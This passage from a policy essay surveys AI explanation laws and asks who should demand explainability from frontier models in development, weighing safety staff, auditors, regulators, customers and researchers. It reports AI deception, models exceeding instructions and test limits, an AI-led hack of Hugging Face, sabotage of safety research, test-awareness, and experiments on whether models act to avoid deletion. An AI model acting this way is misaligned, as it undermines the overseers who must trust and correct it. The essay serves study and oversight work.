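| When Eva can use it | The agent refuses her, or the refusal draws strongly on its score | The bank refuses her on the basis of the agent's output |
| What she can learn | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The agent's role and the main elements of the decision |
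| When it applies | Now | Now or from December 2027, depending on the reading |
| What is uncertain | Which reasons to give, and how far into a trained network they must go | How to explain a refusal when the officer and the agent had different reasons |

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece from the research program AlgoSoc argues that its practical effect may be limited because the GDPR already provides a similar right and Article 86 covers only some high-risk systems. That seems right for refusals that no person reviews. But if a bank's loan officers review refusals conscientiously, Article 86 might be the only one of the two rights that Eva can use. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organization BEUC wants explanations to let people challenge decisions effectively, which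 would bring the two laws closer together.

The software company can't resolve these uncertainties, but it can design for the stricter reading of each law by saving the facts the agent used, the conditions those facts failed to meet, the officer's own reason, and the changes that would have reversed the decision. The GDPR could still change, because proposals to amend it were under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect, according to White & Case.

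### South Korea, Canada and the Pentagon

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It covers businesses that develop AI or offer products or services built on it, and it treats loan screening as a high-impact use. For high-impact uses, businesses must prepare and carry out a plan to explain the system's final results and the main criteria behind them, and to outline the training data. They must also arrange human supervision and keep records of what they did to make the system safe.

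The Korean duty to explain applies only as far as it is technically feasible. A company with an opaque risk network could say that it can't identify the main criteria. In Europe, the CJEU has rejected complexity as an excuse. The Korean rule better reflects what engineers can do, but it gives developers less reason to choose a design they can explain.

Canada's Guideline E-23, from the federal financial regulator OSFI, takes effect on May 1, 2027, and covers the models, including AI, that federally regulated banks and insurers use. A bank has to keep an inventory of its models, rate the risk of each one, and document and review it from design until retirement. It also has to consider explainability, with higher expectations for riskier models. The bank owes all this to OSFI and can largely satisfy the regulator with good documentation, but E-23 doesn't give Eva a right to know why the bank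 refused her.

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning the system's functions on and off. Developers must therefore give operators enough information to control the weapon, but not necessarily a reason for each action it takes.

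The directive also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. European aviation guidance likewise calls for developers to start work on explanations long before approval. The AI Act, by contrast, mostly exempts research and development before a system goes on the market or into use, except for testing under real-world conditions.

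### What British regulators have said about agents

Two British regulators addressed agents directly in the fall of 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, opened a call for evidence on October 8. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

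The ICO's call for evidence contains 30 requests on six themes, according to *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026). Eight concern transparency, more than any other theme. The ICO asked, for example, about summaries an agent could give after a task and audit trails showing what it did and with whose data. It also asked for evidence on tamper-evident logs that record the agent's identity alongside its actions, and on how logs can support multi-stage decisions.

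These questions suit agents better than anything in the AI Act's four articles. In Eva's case, the refusal happened at the last stage but the mistake happened at the first, and only a record of both stages would reveal the mistake. But the ICO was asking for evidence, not setting new requirements. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on November 13, still lists its guidance on these subjects as forthcoming. The regulator also acknowledged in the call that policy alone can't solve many of the problems with agents. Its *Innovation opportunities* includes explainability tools among those that could help companies control agents.

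The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its expectations on November 24 in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms using agents, and their senior managers, remain responsible for meeting their regulatory obligations. A manager who is accountable for an agent's refusals has a strong reason to demand explanations from its developer.

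Developers may also need a license of their own. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that calling a company a technology provider doesn't remove the need for authorization. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to moving money, arranging borrowing or making investments. Some products may need authorization when they launch, and others may come under regulation as they develop. For example, an agent that compares loans might need authorization once an update lets it apply for one, and the developer would have to notice this before releasing the update.

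### Are the duties too abstract to test?

Critics argue that developers can't test whether they have met duties like these. Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent", but two competent engineers could examine the same loan agent and disagree about whether it is. Article 86 doesn't define "clear and meaningful" either. The finance director's demand that payments "must be explainable" had the same problem, but the director was able to revise it a week later, and legislators can't revise a law that quickly.

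The European Commission acknowledged part of the difficulty when it proposed the amendments. Its consultations had found practical problems that could threaten the introduction of important parts of the Act.

People usually reply that technical standards will supply the details. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the EU postponed the high-risk rules partly so that companies would have these standards in time. Danish Standards expects them to help companies turn the legal requirements into concrete processes. Leaving the details to standards makes sense because a standard is easier to revise than a law. A standard could also set different levels for different recipients, as IEEE 7001 does.

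COBALT notes that the standards were still unfinished when the new deadlines were set. They may specify procedures without requiring tests of the results. appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* shows how this could happen. It matches explainability techniques to individual paragraphs of Article 13, which helps with planning, but a developer could use a matching technique for every paragraph and still produce false explanations. A good standard would need a test the agent can fail, like the one in the invoice agent's contract.

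Standards will also leave a gap where Eva most needs help. Under the Act, a high-risk system that follows an official European standard can be presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, including those in Articles 12 to 14. That presumption doesn't extend to the bank's duties under Article 86 or the GDPR. Courts will have to decide case by case what those explanations must contain, and that can take years. The Austrian customer was still trying to enforce her 2019 victory when the CJEU ruled in 2025. Until they do, a bank that buys a loan agent can put its own test for explanations in the contract.

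## Who should hold the expertise to demand explainability from unfinished projects

While a model is still in training, its developer decides which records to keep and whether a grader can see the model's written reasoning. The model has no buyer yet who could demand a test of its explanations, so somebody else has to challenge bad decisions while they are still easy to change.

Whoever does this has to know which explanations engineers can produce. Otherwise they may demand the impossible, such as proof that a large network has no harmful aims, or settle for a heat map. They also have to see the unfinished system. Finally, they need some way to make refusal costly, because the developer could otherwise listen politely and change nothing. There are five main candidates, and each lacks something:

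| Who makes the demand | Knows what is feasible | Sees the unfinished system | Can make refusal costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's safety staff | Yes | Yes | Only if management backs them |
| Customers | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if they are large or act together |
| Independent auditors | Yes, if they specialize in AI | As far as the developer allows | Mostly through publicity |
| Regulators and government institutes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if the law lets them block a release |
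| Outside researchers | Often | Hardly ever | Only through publicity |

### The developer's own safety staff

A developer's safety staff can examine a model every day while it trains. If someone accidentally lets a grader read the model's reasoning, the staff may notice within a week, whereas an outsider may read about it months later. The staff also know which explanation methods have already failed on that model.

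A company can give these employees formal opportunities to object. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI hopes this documentation will develop into *safety cases*, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. It acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The proposal's initial guidelines include investigations of misbehavior, so safety staff could use them to demand the records an investigator would need.

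According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company confines models to sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protections against misuse when outsiders get access. Safety staff could ask for different explanations at each stage.

An internal check has already stopped a release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, the day before its developer event, and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a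 good call*.

This is good evidence that safety concerns can prevail inside a company, but weaker evidence about explainability, because OpenAI's stated reasons are about what the model did. The company might still have released a model that passed the same tests, even if nobody could explain its behavior.

Jackson thinks the decision was right but that OpenAI shouldn't have been the one to make it. OpenAI profits from having the best model on the market, and companies that are behind have an even stronger reason to ignore warnings. OpenAI also plans to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, and outsiders have to take its word that it will fix the faults. An internal check may work well for years and then fail when management changes its mind, and outsiders might not find out.

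### Should safety-minded employees leave?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urges employees who put safety first to quit. He argues that safety work at these companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also doesn't expect governments to regulate in time.

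Bengio's most persuasive evidence is his own career. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to continue the research he loved, and he now calls this motivated reasoning. Employees who believe they are making a company safer may be fooling themselves in the same way. He also quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, on colleagues who accepted the race as inevitable and focused on making their own work as safe as possible.

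Bengio acknowledges real reasons to stay, especially access to far more information and resources than the public has. He also wants readers to join LawZero, his nonprofit for building safe AI, or groups like it. This gives him an interest in their decision, though it also means people who quit have somewhere to go. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

The case for staying is stronger for explainability than for safety work in general. People who leave keep their knowledge of old models but lose access to the next one. If everyone who cared about explanations left, the remaining staff would decide what to record. But employees who stay and can't change anything may only make the project look more responsible than it is.

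Members of a safety team can sensibly decide whether to stay by looking at what the team has stopped or changed over the past year. Someone who helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra has a good reason to stay, but if their written objections have gone unanswered all year, they should probably take Bengio's advice, and could be very useful to an auditor or regulator.

### Customers who pay for understanding

A customer can refuse to buy a system that isn't explainable. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that US agencies prefer interpretable AI for high-stakes work and treat a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost.

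Suppose an agency is choosing between two agents for processing benefit claims. One costs $1 million and is opaque, and the other costs $1.2 million and keeps a readable record of its decisions. The agency expects a 10% chance of a serious failure with either. Finding and fixing the cause would cost $4 million with the opaque agent and $1 million with the readable one. The expected totals are

$1 million + 0.10 × $4 million = $1.4 million

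$1.2 million + 0.10 × $1 million = $1.3 million

The readable agent is therefore the better buy. But if the chance of failure is 5%, the opaque agent costs less in total, at $1.2 million compared with $1.25 million. The choice depends on a probability that the agency mostly has to guess.

The agency also has to know which system people understand better. According to the memo, this would require a ranking of interpretability efforts, which is currently hard to define. Without one, the agency may award the contract to the vendor with the best marketing.

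Customers usually see a product only when it is finished, but they can influence it earlier through an *advance market commitment*, a promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet if it meets certain conditions. The memo suggests such commitments as one way to support interpretability research. A group of agencies could promise to buy an agent that passes an agreed test of its explanations, which would give developers a reason to design for that test from the start. The agencies would need expert advice to set the test, because companies won't work toward one they have no hope of passing.

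But customers pay mainly to reduce their own risks. The company with the invoice agent wants to know why the agent paid Alder Furniture, but it has little reason to pay for a study of whether the underlying model might attack someone else's computers during training.

### Independent auditors

An auditor who can only send questions to a model and read the answers has much the same access as a customer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than this. Apollo Research, a safety lab that took part in the work, explains that looking inside a model can help auditors understand why it behaves as it does, which can make them more confident in claims about its safety.

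The paper also argues for access to things outside the model, such as code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. These would help a great deal in explaining an agent's behavior. If the invoice agent is lenient with suppliers described as "a trusted partner", an auditor could find that phrase in the training data and then test whether a matching pattern inside the model affects its decisions. With access only to the outputs, the auditor would have to guess the phrase first.

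In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Final tests also reveal little about a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and the model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo therefore wants *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with the same access as employees.

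Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised something close to this in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organizations:

| Organization | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
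| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behavior | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The inside of models, mainly to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its part in the pilot as an independent review for both OpenAI and the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work. He is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but says the pilot falls short of what Altman promised.

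The assessors can see material including unfinished models, source code and training data, but only as far as each assessment requires. Talking to employees is harder. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

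According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This seriously restricts anyone studying explainability. For example, if engineers stopped saving some kind of record because it slowed training, the reason may exist only in their memories and a few chat messages.

Apollo did obtain one valuable right. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo has already done so. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite finding. Without this right, an auditor might have published a vague result that readers took for reassurance.

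A METR staff member describes the older kind of audit on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR sent companies a list of questions, and had to explain in advance how each one related to that risk. It could ask whether a model's architecture let it think in something other than English, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said theirs didn't. But it couldn't ask them to describe their training in detail. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners if they know of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

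Auditors can bring the right expertise and, with embedded access, see some of what they need. Their main weakness is that the developer grants this access and can restrict it.

### Regulators and government institutes

A regulator that can refuse approval influences a project long before ruling on it. If an aircraft manufacturer knows that EASA will ask how investigators could reconstruct an AI's actions, it has a good reason to design the recorder early. AI companies selling high-risk systems in Europe will also have legal duties, but few of those duties apply during training.

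In September 2026, EASA gave aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific a list of questions to discuss with developers. Some concern the authority itself, which should ask what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence it needs, what it can review directly, and what may require an independent assessment.

EASA doesn't answer these questions for any particular system. For a network that steers an aircraft on the ground, the answers might look like this:

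| What the authority needs | For the steering network |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Someone who can tell whether a heat map is evidence that the network follows the taxiway markings |
| Documents | The sources of the training images, the network's limits and the pilots' role |
| Audit access | Saved versions of the network and the recordings from failed tests |
| Test evidence | Results with faded markings, rain and glare, including tests that alter only the markings |
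| Independent assessment | A laboratory that can change the network's internal activity and see whether the steering changes |

EASA suggests forming a group with expertise in safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors. The list suits most questions about an aircraft, but it doesn't explicitly include anyone who studies the inside of neural networks, so an authority with the whole group could still accept a false explanation.

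EASA recommends early, nonbinding meetings where a developer can show an immature design without worrying that a passing remark will become a requirement. At such a meeting, the authority might notice that the steering network's recorder saves only the final command, and the developer could fix this before choosing the hardware. The developer can ignore the advice but will later need approval from the same authority. Where no later approval is required, the developer has much less reason to follow the advice.

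The UK AI Security Institute, one of the government institutes that test leading AI models, can sometimes examine a model before its public release. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the institute tested whether four models working as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research, and one of the four was an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. The institute had the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5, so its testers could look for the reasons behind a suspicious action by Claude but had less evidence to explain one by GPT-5. This difference suggests that what the institute can see depends on what a company agrees to share.

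The US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also relied on agreements. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their release. The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes extending such cooperation to interpretability. Government experts would look for national security weaknesses in a model, and companies and interpretability organizations would help find and fix the causes. A joint team makes sense because very few people understand both neural networks and weapons or intelligence work.

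Neither kind of agreement includes the power to stop a release. Jackson cites a report that a UK institute published after GPT-6 Astra came out. The institute found that the model carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Jackson wants a framework that lets governments assess a model and decide whether it is safe enough to release.

Government testing can also create risks. OpenAI says some of its models, running with reduced safeguards, reached the public internet and went beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests by outside groups. The UK institute was one of those groups. An institute that wants early access to dangerous models therefore needs people who can contain them.

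### Outside researchers

Researchers who have no contract with a company can ask questions that the company would rather avoid and that an auditor has agreed not to ask. Their questions can also be very specific. For example, *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes several experiments to find out why the model carried out the hack.

In one experiment, researchers would train the model on invented documents until it believed that, under a new law, hacking outside companies would lead to an investigation of the model and possibly its deletion. They would then see whether it still hacked. If it stopped, its behavior is probably influenced by what it expects to happen to it. If it continued, it might not care about the consequences, or it might expect to get away with it. Another experiment would make the model believe that one action earns the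 reward in training and a different one gets it deployed. A model that gave up the reward would seem to care about being deployed.

McCluskey wanted developers to change an AI's beliefs in this way but didn't know whether it was feasible. These researchers have a method in mind, but to use it they need access to the model partway through training, which an ordinary customer account doesn't provide.

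*Structured Access for Third Party Research* found that researchers often can't do the work they want because they have too little access to models. Its interviews and review of published safety research also indicated that the access they need varies greatly by field. Some studies require only repeated answers to the same question, while a study of neurons requires the model's activations. The paper recommends research interfaces that provide such access to proprietary models. These interfaces would help most with released models, but a company could open one to selected researchers before release.

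A far more radical idea is "total research transparency", part of a plan by the AI Futures Project for a deal between the United States and China. Outsiders could see almost everything an AI researcher can see and run the same experiments, but the model's weights would stay secure. The METR staff member writing for Planned Obsolescence likes this idea because nobody would have to know in advance which information will matter, and experts at competing companies could spot broken rules. But the writer calls it "a very tall order" because companies would lose most of the value of their secrets, and considers a more limited system based on audits more likely.

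### Would developers change what they release?

A commenter on Filan's essay about understanding AI systems before release raised a problem that affects all five groups. Someone might say that if they ran the world, they would allow no powerful system into use until people understood its mechanism. Saying that asking for this understanding will make real developers hold back dangerous systems is a different claim. The commenter wanted more arguments for the second claim and would not be swayed by arguments for the first.

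Filan replied that the two claims might concern risks of different sizes. He thought pressing for mechanistic understanding would help with fairly likely dangers, but hadn't argued for this in the essay. The commenter answered that the second claim also depends on getting people to use the methods. Filan explained that a prohibitively expensive method wouldn't really let developers find out whether their system is dangerous.

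The commenter is right that a good method isn't enough, and Filan is right that cost matters. A developer who cares only about money will provide an explanation if

E < q × L

where E is what the explanation costs, q is the chance that refusing brings a penalty, and L is the loss from that penalty. Suppose explaining a model's behavior in one training run would cost $20 million in staff time and delay. A regulator with a 10% chance of noticing a refusal and blocking a release worth $500 million creates an expected loss of $50 million, so the developer should comply. An auditor whose critical report would certainly cost $5 million in sales doesn't change the decision. Research can lower E, but somebody still has to raise q or L.

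Some developers also care about safety for its own sake. OpenAI looked for a problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, found one and didn't release the model, which gives Filan's assumption some support. However, the evidence came from testing the model's behavior, not from looking inside it.

Filan also told a commenter that he imagined systems in training would have no access to anything that could cause a catastrophe, such as the internet, and that he wanted the analysis finished before they got such access. The Hugging Face attack wasn't a catastrophe, but a model that can reach other companies' computers during development has the kind of access Filan assumed it would lack. By his standard, the demand for explanations has to come before the model gets that access, which may be months before release.

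### Ways to divide the work

Since no single group has the knowledge, the access and the power, it makes sense to combine several. Before a large training run, the developer's safety staff could write down what the model will be able to reach, which records they will keep, and which questions about its behavior they expect to be able to answer. An embedded auditor would check these statements against the real system. A regulator would receive the report and could order the developer to pause the run or fix the records.

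Under this arrangement, the regulator would need a legal right to see what the auditor saw and enough expertise to recognize a weak audit, but it would not have to interpret neurons itself. The auditor would no longer depend entirely on the developer's goodwill for access.

Outside researchers could send experiments to the auditor. For example, the auditor could run the test with the invented law on OpenAI's model and publish the result without releasing the model. If there were too many requests, a small panel could choose which experiments to run, but the developer shouldn't be able to veto them.

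Customers could help by refusing to buy from companies that haven't had such an audit. This is much easier than judging explanations themselves, and a hundred small buyers can use the same report.

Documents and ordinary tests could be enough to audit an update that makes an agent slightly faster. The deepest access, including access to the model's internals, makes most sense when a model is far more capable than the last one or when the decision to release it depends on the audit.

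Countries without a regulator for AI models can start with a weaker version, in which a government institute and private auditors work together under agreements with the companies. The agreements should at least let the auditor announce that a company has refused access. The risk of such an announcement discourages refusal somewhat, though probably not enough to deter a company in a close race.

### Capture, secrecy, talent and delay

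Auditors may go easy on companies that pay them or might hire them. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire deserves some credit for refusing, but the next assessor might hope for a similar offer. OpenAI's rules for the pilot include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. A better protection would be a common fund that companies pay into, with a regulator paying auditors from it and assigning them to projects. Regulators can be captured too, so auditors should be free to publish without the regulator's approval.

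Companies reasonably worry that auditors will leak their methods. This is a good reason to have auditors work on the company's premises, as they do in OpenAI's pilot, but not to hide the findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge, though readers still have to trust Apollo about evidence they can't see. A regulator with access to the full report could reduce this problem, much as European courts can examine trade secrets that a rejected loan applicant may not see.

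Secrecy also makes audits worse. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything that went into its report, and new considerations came up when more people could discuss it. Auditors should therefore be able to consult a few outside experts early, under the same confidentiality rules.

There may not be enough people who can do this work. Apollo's pilot takes six people four months, or 24 person-months. At that rate, reviewing three training runs a year at each of four companies would take 288 person-months, or 24 people working full time. That number is manageable, but the reviewers need rare skills, and the companies can usually pay them more. Some of the employees who follow Bengio's advice could fill these jobs. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers were among those who found the pilot's conditions unacceptable, and people who have worked inside a company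 are well placed to notice what its assessors can't see.

The last objection is that reviews delay useful products and give an advantage to companies that avoid review. A four-month review could delay a model's release by four months if it starts when the model is finished, but the delay may be only one month if it starts three months before training ends. A regulator could also set itself a deadline, provided the time is counted only from when the developer has handed over the necessary records.

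Competition is a harder problem. Jackson expects that rivals may take advantage when one company holds back a model, so the same demands should apply to every company working at that level. A company in another country may still escape them. Regulators can partly address this by applying the demands to any model sold in their market, but they could not reach a developer that uses its model only internally in a country with no such rules.
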